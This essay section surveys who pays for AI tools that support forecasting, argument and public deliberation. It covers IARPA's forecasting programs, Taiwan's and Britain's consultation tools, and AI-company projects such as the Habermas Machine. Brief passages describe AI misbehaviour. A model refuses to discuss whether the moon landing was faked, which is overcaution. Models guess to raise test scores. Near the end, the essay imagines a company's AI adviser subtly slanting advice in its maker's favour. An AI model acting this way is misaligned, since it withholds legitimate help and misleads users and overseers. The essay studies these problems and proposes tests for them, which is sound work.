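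Donors with AI fortunes may understand these tools better than most philanthropists, and may act faster. But some of the most useful projects could be awkward for them. For example, an independent test of whether chatbots flatter their users might embarrass the company whose shares fund the test. The new donors could also decide that their own companies are the best place to do the work, since those companies already have the models, engineers and computing power that a charity has to buy.

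## Governments as funders and buyers

Governments can spend far more than foundations, and economists have long seen them as the natural funders of public goods. A town council, for example, can tax everyone who would benefit from a deliberation tool that no resident would buy alone.

Governments are also the most likely customers for strategic analysis, because they make the decisions it would inform. A finance ministry could use a forecast of emissions under five different carbon taxes to help set the tax, but few companies have any use for one. The ministry also acts for everyone who would gain from a better tax, so in principle it should pay close to what the forecast is worth to the country. In practice, the official who decides whether to buy it gains little from a better tax and may suffer if the forecast embarrasses a minister.

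### The ACE tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies. In 2010 it launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a competition to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts. According to an official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who later scored them against what happened. One early question, quoted in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

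IARPA wanted forecasts more than 50% better than the simple average of a comparison group. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was about 70% better, a bigger improvement than the other four teams combined. It put volunteers into teams, gave them a one-hour online course that made them about 10% more accurate, and gave more weight to people with good records. Its software moved the combined forecast further from 50%. If several accurate people averaged 70%, the software might raise the figure to 90%, because each of them probably knew only part of the evidence.

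The labor was cheap because volunteers received a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, though many spent dozens of hours a week on the questions. The case study gives no figure for the cost of the whole program.

The 70% compares Good Judgment with a crowd of ordinary forecasters. It doesn't show that volunteers beat professional analysts who can read secret documents.

### What the agencies did with the forecasts

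A better comparison with analysts comes from a prediction market that IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office opened on the government's classified network, also in 2010. Players traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) says that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The psychologist David Mandel thinks it is too soon to say that the market beat the reports. Intelligence reports seldom give numbers, so the researchers who compared the two had to rely on readers' estimates of the probabilities the reports implied.

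Hardly anyone used the market, whatever its accuracy. One official told Samotin and colleagues that between 10 and 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it in its lifetime, or at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, agreed to run the market and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and its funding ran out in 2020. The agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training course, but none of the officials knew of any attempt to include ACE's polling forecasts in a finished report.

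Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent. Of these, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, 56% a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty using the systems or understanding how they worked. Most of the professionals came from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting, so they may have been friendlier to it than their colleagues.

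In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, the blogger mwstory suspects that forecasters blame bureaucracy partly because it suits them, and says he often meets leaders who are keen to try these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* suggests that IARPA picked questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. Officials who saw no use for the forecasts may have been shown forecasts on the wrong questions. Bureaucracy and poorly chosen questions are both plausible explanations, but they call for different remedies. A funder could pay for better questions fairly cheaply, whereas changing how an agency promotes its analysts would take years.

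ACE had more influence abroad. *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'* credits it and similar programs with inspiring Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform inside the British government. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Sweden and Japan have also tried the idea. Neither account shows that the forecasts changed a decision.

### From forecasts to arguments

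IARPA's next program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), tested whether people and statistical models forecast better together. In one system, 1,085 volunteers answered 398 questions and could see a model's prediction before giving their own. The system then combined both kinds of forecast, giving more weight to recent ones and to those from skilled forecasters. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* found that the combination was more accurate than people working without the models.

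CREATE, a program on structured argument, was much more expensive. The University of Melbourne's *Melbourne awarded up to $US19m for Intelligence research* put the total at more than $100 million for four teams and called the program perhaps one of the largest research efforts to improve human reasoning. Melbourne's platform, SWARM, let each member of a group draft an answer to an intelligence question. The group commented on and rated the drafts, then turned the best into a report.

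In a large trial, professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on SWARM than with their organizations' usual methods. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* reports a difference of 1.37 standard deviations, which means the average SWARM report would score higher than about 91% of ordinary ones if scores followed a normal curve. The result is impressive, but SWARM's developers ran the trial, and it measured how good the reasoning was, not whether the conclusions were true.

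*The SWARM Platform*, from the university's Hunt Lab, reports that only the Melbourne team went on to the second phase. The $100 million was therefore planned spending, and the actual amount was probably much lower. IARPA has suggested that CREATE's platforms would also suit science, law and policy. Nobody has documented an agency using SWARM in its routine work.

The latest program in the series, REASON, comes closest to a modern epistemic application. IARPA's *REASON* compares the intended tool to a grammar checker. While an analyst drafts a report, it would point out weak steps in her argument and evidence she had missed, including evidence against her view. The agency's motive goes back to the intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had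 made it up, and analysts discounted the contrary evidence. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) announced nearly four years of investment, with an independent team to test the systems. According to GovConWire, each round of tests was to use about 20 draft reports. IARPA's program page lists no results so far.

IARPA's newest work consists of five AI programs, released in April, that deal with satellite imagery, circuit design, language and video (IARPA, 2026). They should help analysts extract facts from difficult material, but IARPA describes none of them as a tool for forecasting or argument.

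### Consulting the public

Taiwan has the longest experience with software for public debate. In 2014 volunteers from the civic technology group g0v set up vTaiwan, a process for working out rules on new technology with officials and the public. In its best-known debate, about Uber, people wrote short statements and voted on each other's, but they couldn't reply, which left little room for quarrels. A program called Polis grouped people who voted alike and highlighted the statements that won support in every group. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on matters such as insurance and driver licensing, and the government's new rules reflected this. But vTaiwan's conclusions never bound the government, and officials used the process less after its first few years.

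In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss online fraud in small video groups. Software managed the speaking turns, and AI helped summarize the discussions. Parliament passed a law against fraudulent advertising that summer. The ministry already wanted to act on fraud, so it is hard to know how much the discussions affected the law.

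The British government has concentrated on the more modest problem of reading responses to public consultations. It runs 500 to 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost of analyzing a single consultation by hand at up to £100,000. The Incubator, a unit of government engineers, built a tool called Consult that uses a language model to list common themes and then marks which ones appear in each response. Officials can correct the results at both stages.

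The unit tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and published the results in *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Officials left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Its F1 score, which falls when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one, was 0.76 out of 1. Two human reviewers in an earlier test had scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. However, the Scottish officials saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and took a median of 23 seconds per response. Some of the agreement may have come from officials accepting reasonable suggestions that they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

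Consult was weakest at identifying ideas that weren't on its list of themes. It used the label "other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' labels were mistakes or marked only negative comments, but others marked new themes, which may be what a government holds a consultation to find. Makinson and colleagues point out that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult had shortened, so the problem should be fixable.

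Consult did better in a later test on more than 50,000 responses about the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's F1 scores against two groups of reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The announcement also says that Consult matched at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. That comparison is unfair to the reviewers because Consult had two chances to find a match and they had one.

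By the latest count in the UK government's plan for digital services, Consult has handled 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and every central department should be able to use it from 2027. The transport department has its own tool, which it says has saved about 15,000 hours. In a report quoted in Highways Magazine, the department acknowledges that "ground truth is slippery" in this work because experts disagree about what a response means.

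Cheap AI has also made consultations easier to rig. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the British health department judged bots to have written 77% of almost 120,000 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on vapes. The department excluded them, but if it had missed them, a tool that ranks themes by frequency would have put the bots' complaints at the top. Taiwan's random selection largely avoids this problem, because lobbyists can't sign up large numbers of fake citizens for a video call. Participants also hear each other's reasons, unlike respondents to a British consultation, who never meet.

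### How much governments spend

Published figures mix plans with payments, and tools with AI in general.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE | More than $100 million | Planned total for four teams working on structured argument |
| HFC | $14.5 million | One team's contract |
| UK Research and Innovation, 2026–2030 | £1.6 billion | AI research of all kinds |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | AI companies and infrastructure |

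The first two sums are dedicated to epistemic tools and research on them. The defense company Raytheon BBN won the contract in 2018, according to Intelligence Community News. The other two sums, from a UK government announcement on research and the annual report of the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), are for AI in general and should not be counted in a total for this field.

The Incubator for AI, which builds Consult, has a small budget. Its roughly 60 staff also build tools for planning records and transcription. If each employee costs £100,000 a year, the whole unit costs £6 million a year, or 1.5% of what UK Research and Innovation will spend on AI in an average year.

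Other public funding is scattered. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £50 million program, Scaling Trust, on AI agents that can negotiate and check agreements for people. These agents are close to the automated negotiators Forethought proposed, though much of the program's work concerns security. AI4Deliberation, a project on mass public debate, began in 2025 with support from the European Union's research budget. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has reduced its support for part of the field. It announced in April 2025 that it would stop supporting research to combat misinformation where the work might infringe on protected speech, and it canceled many existing grants.

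Given these figures, the fourth premise needs some revision. CREATE's planned budget was about three times the $34.1 million in philanthropic forecasting grants described earlier. The United States has been willing to fund research on judgment, at least for its intelligence agencies, but much less willing to pay for putting the results to use.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

All the IARPA programs relied mainly on push funding (payment in advance), but in HFC, IARPA also tried pull funding on a small scale, through a public contest with $200,000 in prizes. According to HeroX, which hosted the contest, contestants answered largely the same questions as the funded teams.

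The prize money was 1.4% of Raytheon's contract, and IARPA paid it only to people whose forecasts did well. A prize that small suits someone who already has a method and a computer. It couldn't have paid for recruiting a thousand volunteers, but contestants could use forecasts from volunteers IARPA had recruited with its ordinary budget. The prize made earlier push funding more valuable but would have been a poor replacement for it.

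A larger promise could pay for development. Take the earlier example of a policy forecaster that costs $10 million to build and brings in $5 million. If success were certain, a promise of just over $5 million would be enough. If the developer has only an even chance of success, it needs $20 million when it succeeds to cover the risk, so the promise has to exceed $15 million. In general, with a cost *c*, ordinary revenue *R* and a chance of success *p*, the promise has to be more than

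*c*/*p* − *R*.

A government that promises $16 million for a working tool pays nothing if the tool fails. The promise attracts only developers who think their chances are close to even or better, whereas a full grant of $10 million would also attract those who privately expected to fail. The drawback is that the developer needs $10 million up front. Large companies have it and charities usually don't, so a funder might combine the promise with a small grant.

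The best-known precedent is a 2009 promise by five governments and the Gates Foundation to spend $1.5 billion on vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. If a manufacturer's vaccine met a published standard and countries asked for it, the manufacturer received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its supply, with the donors' fund paying half. It had to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 a dose. Two companies had nearly finished developing vaccines when the donors signed, so the money probably did more to get factories built than to get new vaccines invented.

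A group of governments could make a similar promise of $16 million for an audited policy-forecasting service. The terms might be these:

1. Quality test. Each year an independent auditor sets 400 questions about the course of policies, all of which resolve within 12 months. To qualify, a service has to beat the best general model given the same documents, and any market price, by a margin that the auditor announces beforehand.
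2. Price. A public agency that orders a forecast pays $1,000 from its own budget, and the fund adds $4,000. The fund covers 4,000 forecasts. After that, the service has to keep selling at $1,000 for five years.
3. Payment. The service gets half of the $4,000 on delivery and half after the next annual audit, provided it passes again. It publishes each forecast with its reasoning after three months, unless the agency shows a security reason not to.

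The large number of questions is necessary because a single forecast is a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after the outcome is known. The comparison with a general model keeps the fund from paying for what departments could get from an ordinary chatbot. The agency's $1,000 serves the same purpose as the countries' requests for vaccine, since it gives officials some reason not to order forecasts they don't want.

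Developers would still try to game the scheme. One could enter 20 slightly different programs and keep whichever got lucky. If a mediocre program has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, at least one of the 20 will pass 64% of the time. The auditor should therefore allow one entry per owner and require a second year's success before large payments start. A service might also spend far more computing power on test questions than on customers' questions, unless the auditor mixes the test questions with ordinary orders. Agencies could cheat too. A department with money left at the end of its budget year might order 50 pointless forecasts, and one that asks whether its own project will finish on time can influence the outcome.

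The hardest problem is that the test covers only questions that eventually get a definite answer, so a service could earn the full $16 million and still give poor advice about carbon taxes. Reviewers could grade the reasoning behind such advice, as CREATE's did, but developers would have an incentive to write whatever persuades reviewers.

### Why governments make difficult customers

A government that pays for judgment may want to control it. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy institute, advised putting a new forecasting platform in a central office such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which also houses IARPA. ODNI had about 2,000 employees at the start of President Trump's second term and little more than half that by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer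 (2026). *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the office's acting head announced a 30% staff reduction that month and said a fifth round of dismissals was under way, but did not disclose how many people it affected. Supporters of the cuts say the office had grown far beyond its purpose. A former CIA officer quoted in a June article by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized". A forecasting team there would have had trouble surviving, let alone telling its superiors that a policy was likely to fail. A service would be better protected if several governments funded it together under a contract that none of them could cancel alone.

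Secrecy reduces the public benefit that justified government funding. Outsiders couldn't read the classified market's forecasts or learn from its mistakes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's confidential advice to agencies has the same problem. Perry World House recommended running a classified platform and an open one together. That seems sensible, since much of what a government needs to predict, such as an election or a harvest abroad, isn't secret.

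Slow purchasing does more damage when the product is AI. IARPA asked for REASON proposals on March 20, 2023, six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and planned almost four years of work. A team that designed its system around the models of that spring would have had to rebuild it several times. The British government built Redbox, an assistant that summarized documents and drafted briefings for 5,330 officials at its peak, but stopped developing it once Microsoft and others sold comparable tools. Some public funders adapt faster. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes "bold revisions" to its programs to keep up with AI, and stresses that program directors must be free to stop work as well as expand it.

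Officials' dislike of being scored may be the hardest obstacle to remove, because money does little to change it. ACE's organizers found analysts reluctant to give numbers that someone could later check, and letting people forecast anonymously made it easier. Anonymity won't protect a minister, though, because once a published forecast has warned that her project will be late, she can't claim that nobody saw the delay coming. Managers in companies with internal prediction markets lose the same excuse. A government could make ministers more willing to request forecasts by delaying publication until after the next election, but voters would then get the forecasts too late to use them.

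## What AI companies spend on this themselves

AI companies already have the models, chips and engineers that this work needs, so a company that decided deliberation tools mattered could put a team on them next month. Several have funded such work without expecting to sell it. OpenAI's two best-known grants total about $2 million, or 0.01% of its 2025 research and development spending. The companies may have spent more on their own research projects, but they haven't published the budgets.

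### Two grants from OpenAI

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced that the company's nonprofit arm would give ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with letting the public help decide what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that far more than ten were qualified, which suggests that small deliberation projects lacked money more than they lacked capable people. But even 100 teams at $100,000 each would have used only $10 million.

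One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. Other results showed how hard it is to consult the public well. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a company that asked only once might follow views people no longer held. Some found that volunteers recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

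OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with. However, none of the ten prototypes seems to have become a product. In January 2025, a software index showed that the code OpenAI shared from the teams had not been updated since March 2024, though some teams may have continued their work elsewhere.

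OpenAI has also funded research at Duke University to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgments. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’* reported in 2024 that the grant was part of a three-year, $1 million award. The lead researcher, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, said he couldn't talk about the work. Duke University's *Making Moral AI* dates the award from July 2022 to June 2026. OpenAI hasn't announced a product based on the research.

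Sinnott-Armstrong and several colleagues have published related research, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI paid for it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. Simple AI models usually assume that people have stable preferences and add up the relevant facts with fixed weights. Half the participants didn't reason that way. For example, someone might ignore a patient's age below 60 but give it a lot of weight above that. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

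Those four people show why predicting moral judgments is different from helping people make them. A program that had learned their first answers would have kept repeating opinions they no longer held. A Socratic coach might have helped them change their minds sooner.

### Rules written by the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model judge answers against a constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave. In 2023 it tried a constitution that the public had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals, using the same Polis software as Taiwan's debate about Uber. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that a chatbot of the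 time couldn't follow, such as reporting crimes, which left 275.

To keep a large group from outvoting a small one, the researchers scored each rule by multiplying the rates of agreement in the two groups that Polis identified:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A rule supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores 0.48, while one supported by 86% of each scores 0.74. The researchers set the cutoff at about 0.72, which gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

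The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models were equally good at language and mathematics, but the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer. However, the researchers had chosen some of their questions to bring out differences, and they could not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

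Anthropic never released the model trained on the public's principles, but when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one of them, about respecting disability rights, to its own list. In January 2026 it replaced that list with a much longer constitution, which its own staff mostly wrote.

### The Habermas Machine

The most thoroughly tested deliberation tool from a large AI company is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. It works in five steps:

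1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and software uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
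5. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Professional mediators might have done better, and the human mediators couldn't revise their statements after criticism. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group's opinions.

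The discussions also changed people's minds slightly. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five that moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split went from 20 to 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no increase. Opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the method matters more than who carries it out.

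The system cannot check facts. If five people share a false belief about crime, it will write a clear statement of that belief and they will probably endorse it. A real citizens' assembly addresses this by hearing from experts, but the researchers left out that stage when they tested the system on a representative group of 200 people.

Google has published the questions and data but hasn't turned the Habermas Machine into a product. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, describes problems to solve before governments rely on it. For example, the second model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English, which would have much the same effect as miscounting their votes in the simulated election.

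*Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit on deliberation, because participants still have to read, write and return. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. This would save people time, but they might miss the part of the process that changes minds. In two-thirds of rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants said the group's final statement expressed their view better than what they had first written.

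Jigsaw, another part of Google, has used simpler tools with the public. In 2025 it used AI to organize the results of an online town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Local leaders told Jigsaw that this had saved the county an average of 28 work days, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky town experimented with AI. The results were stunning*. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a later series of conversations with more than 2,500 Americans. Jigsaw shares its code publicly but still calls it a proof of concept.

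### Better models or better tools

Most of the companies' recent work in this area has gone into their models' own honesty and judgment. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that models make things up partly because standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for declining to answer, so guessing raises a model's score. They compared two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older model answered almost all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer about half, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first, although it gave wrong answers nearly three times as often.

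Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets standards for Claude that go beyond accuracy, and nobody outside the company can say what meeting them costs. Claude should not tell even white lies, and should be exactly as confident as the evidence justifies. The constitution treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, so Claude should take moral intuitions seriously even when they don't fit a theory, and should act well without first deciding which theory is right. Claude should also protect people's ability to think for themselves.

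Improvements like these reach every user at once, without anyone having to persuade a town council to adopt them. But they don't do the same job as a dedicated tool. A model with good moral judgment can tell a manager whether to report her colleague, while a coaching tool is meant to make her better at answering such questions herself. A better model also doesn't recruit a representative group of citizens or give each of them an equal vote.

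Much of the work on honesty counts as incidental spending, because companies would do it anyway to keep their customers. The Habermas Machine, the public constitution and OpenAI's grant program were dedicated projects.

Some company programs survey the public but don't help people deliberate. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and had earlier used an AI interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users. The results could help governments and companies understand what people want, but participants didn't hear each other's reasons, so they had little opportunity to reconsider their views.

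### Chips matter more than cash

Charities can afford to build scaffolds around a model, but some improvements require changing the model itself. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, an older and smaller model that Google had trained for the task. This version seemed to do better than the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro working from written instructions, which anyone could have written. Only Google could have given Gemini the same full training.

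Buying a model's answers is a poor substitute for training it, because the buyer gets text and the model stays the same. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million answers to train its reasoning model. At 10,000 tokens each, that many answers from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.1 million at list price, slightly more than OpenAI's ten democratic input grants combined.

Chips also matter more to an AI company than money does, since even Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, has sometimes run short of computing power. A $1 million donation wouldn't affect its plans, but whether a research team can run its experiments could depend on having chips reserved for it.

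In his article for Forethought, Finnveden wants AI companies to have their own teams for forecasting and similar work. One reason is that such a team could plan around the company's next model and use prototypes that outsiders can't. If companies' internal models get so far ahead that outside groups can't compete, somebody inside should already be doing the work.

He also wants the companies to use the tools themselves. He thinks that most of the danger of AI taking over comes from powerful people underestimating it, and that his estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if they had accurate beliefs. An in-house team can find out what its colleagues need to know before they decide whether to release a model. In 2024 his main doubt was whether AI was good enough to help, but that doubt is much weaker now that AI forecasters roughly match the best human forecasters. His other worry,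 that later models would make the work's effect negligible, remains.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

A team inside an AI company needs to keep its share of the company's computing power. The best-known test of this began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

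The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups and continued alignment research without the promised allocation.

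Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it set aside would have been a smaller share of the company's total each year, because the promise covered only a share of what the company had in 2023. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would make up less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes companies will reserve computing power for epistemic tools. OpenAI's alignment team had one of the company's founders in charge, a public promise behind it, and a subject that mattered to the company's own future. A deliberation team would probably have none of these advantages. A stronger commitment would specify how much computing power the team should receive each quarter and let an outside auditor publish how much it had received.

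### Whether the legal form of a company matters

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so they have a legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit, but outsiders have little power to enforce it. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so a town that wanted a better deliberation tool could not sue. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

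Giving control to people with no financial stake in a company might have more effect. Anthropic created a trust of such people that can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can pick directors who care about public deliberation, but they don't set the research budget.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its board. The foundation can spend its wealth on things the company would never sell. Its early grants have gone to projects such as relieving medical debt and finding new uses for old drugs, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. But most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so it also has a reason to want the company to pursue revenue.

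Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company controlled by a foundation, is an older example that suggests what to expect. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives away more than $1 billion a year, much of it for scientific research, but the company still concentrates on diabetes and obesity, two of the most profitable markets in medicine. Foundation ownership has more clearly changed where much of the profit goes than what the company develops.

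The Habermas Machine came from a subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no special duty to the public. This suggests that having researchers who want to do the work, and managers who let them, can matter more than a company's legal form, though one project doesn't prove that legal form is irrelevant.

### Advisers that work for their maker

If companies do this work well, their tools could also slant advice in the companies' favor without users noticing. Suppose a legislator asks an AI adviser whether AI companies should be liable for the harm their products do. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of Americans named such liability among the three best ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity. But the company that built the adviser would have to pay the damages. Its adviser could give an answer in which every sentence was true but the drawbacks of liability came first and the benefits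 last, and the legislator might never notice the slant.

Only 15% of the people Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. AI companies had the lowest figure of any institution in the survey. People who don't trust a company to make these decisions may not want its help with their own, though the survey question wasn't about advice.

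A company could also keep its best tools for itself. Forethought warns that whoever has them could turn better information into money or political influence, and use that to stay ahead. This is a drawback of Finnveden's recommendation to build the tools inside AI companies. He thinks it could be essential for governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time as the companies, so that they can check on each other.

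The usual reply to the worry about bias is that outsiders can test for it. Finnveden suggests asking an AI pairs of similar questions, only one of which involves its developer's interests. For example, an evaluator could ask about liability for carmakers and then for AI companies, and look for a change in tone, sources or willingness to answer. Another test would measure whether people know more or less about a subject after discussing it with the AI. He also suggests a law against paying developers to make their AI more favorable to the payer.

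Companies have begun to publish some of their own tests. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness, along with the code, and reported that models from Google and xAI had scored slightly higher than its own. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine had pushed people toward particular opinions. In their trial with 200 citizens, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%. Across the nine questions, they found no significant link between the slant of the AI's statements and how the groups' opinions shifted. With such a small sample, the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Other researchers can repeat it because the data are public, but they can't run the same check on an adviser that a company lets only its own staff use.
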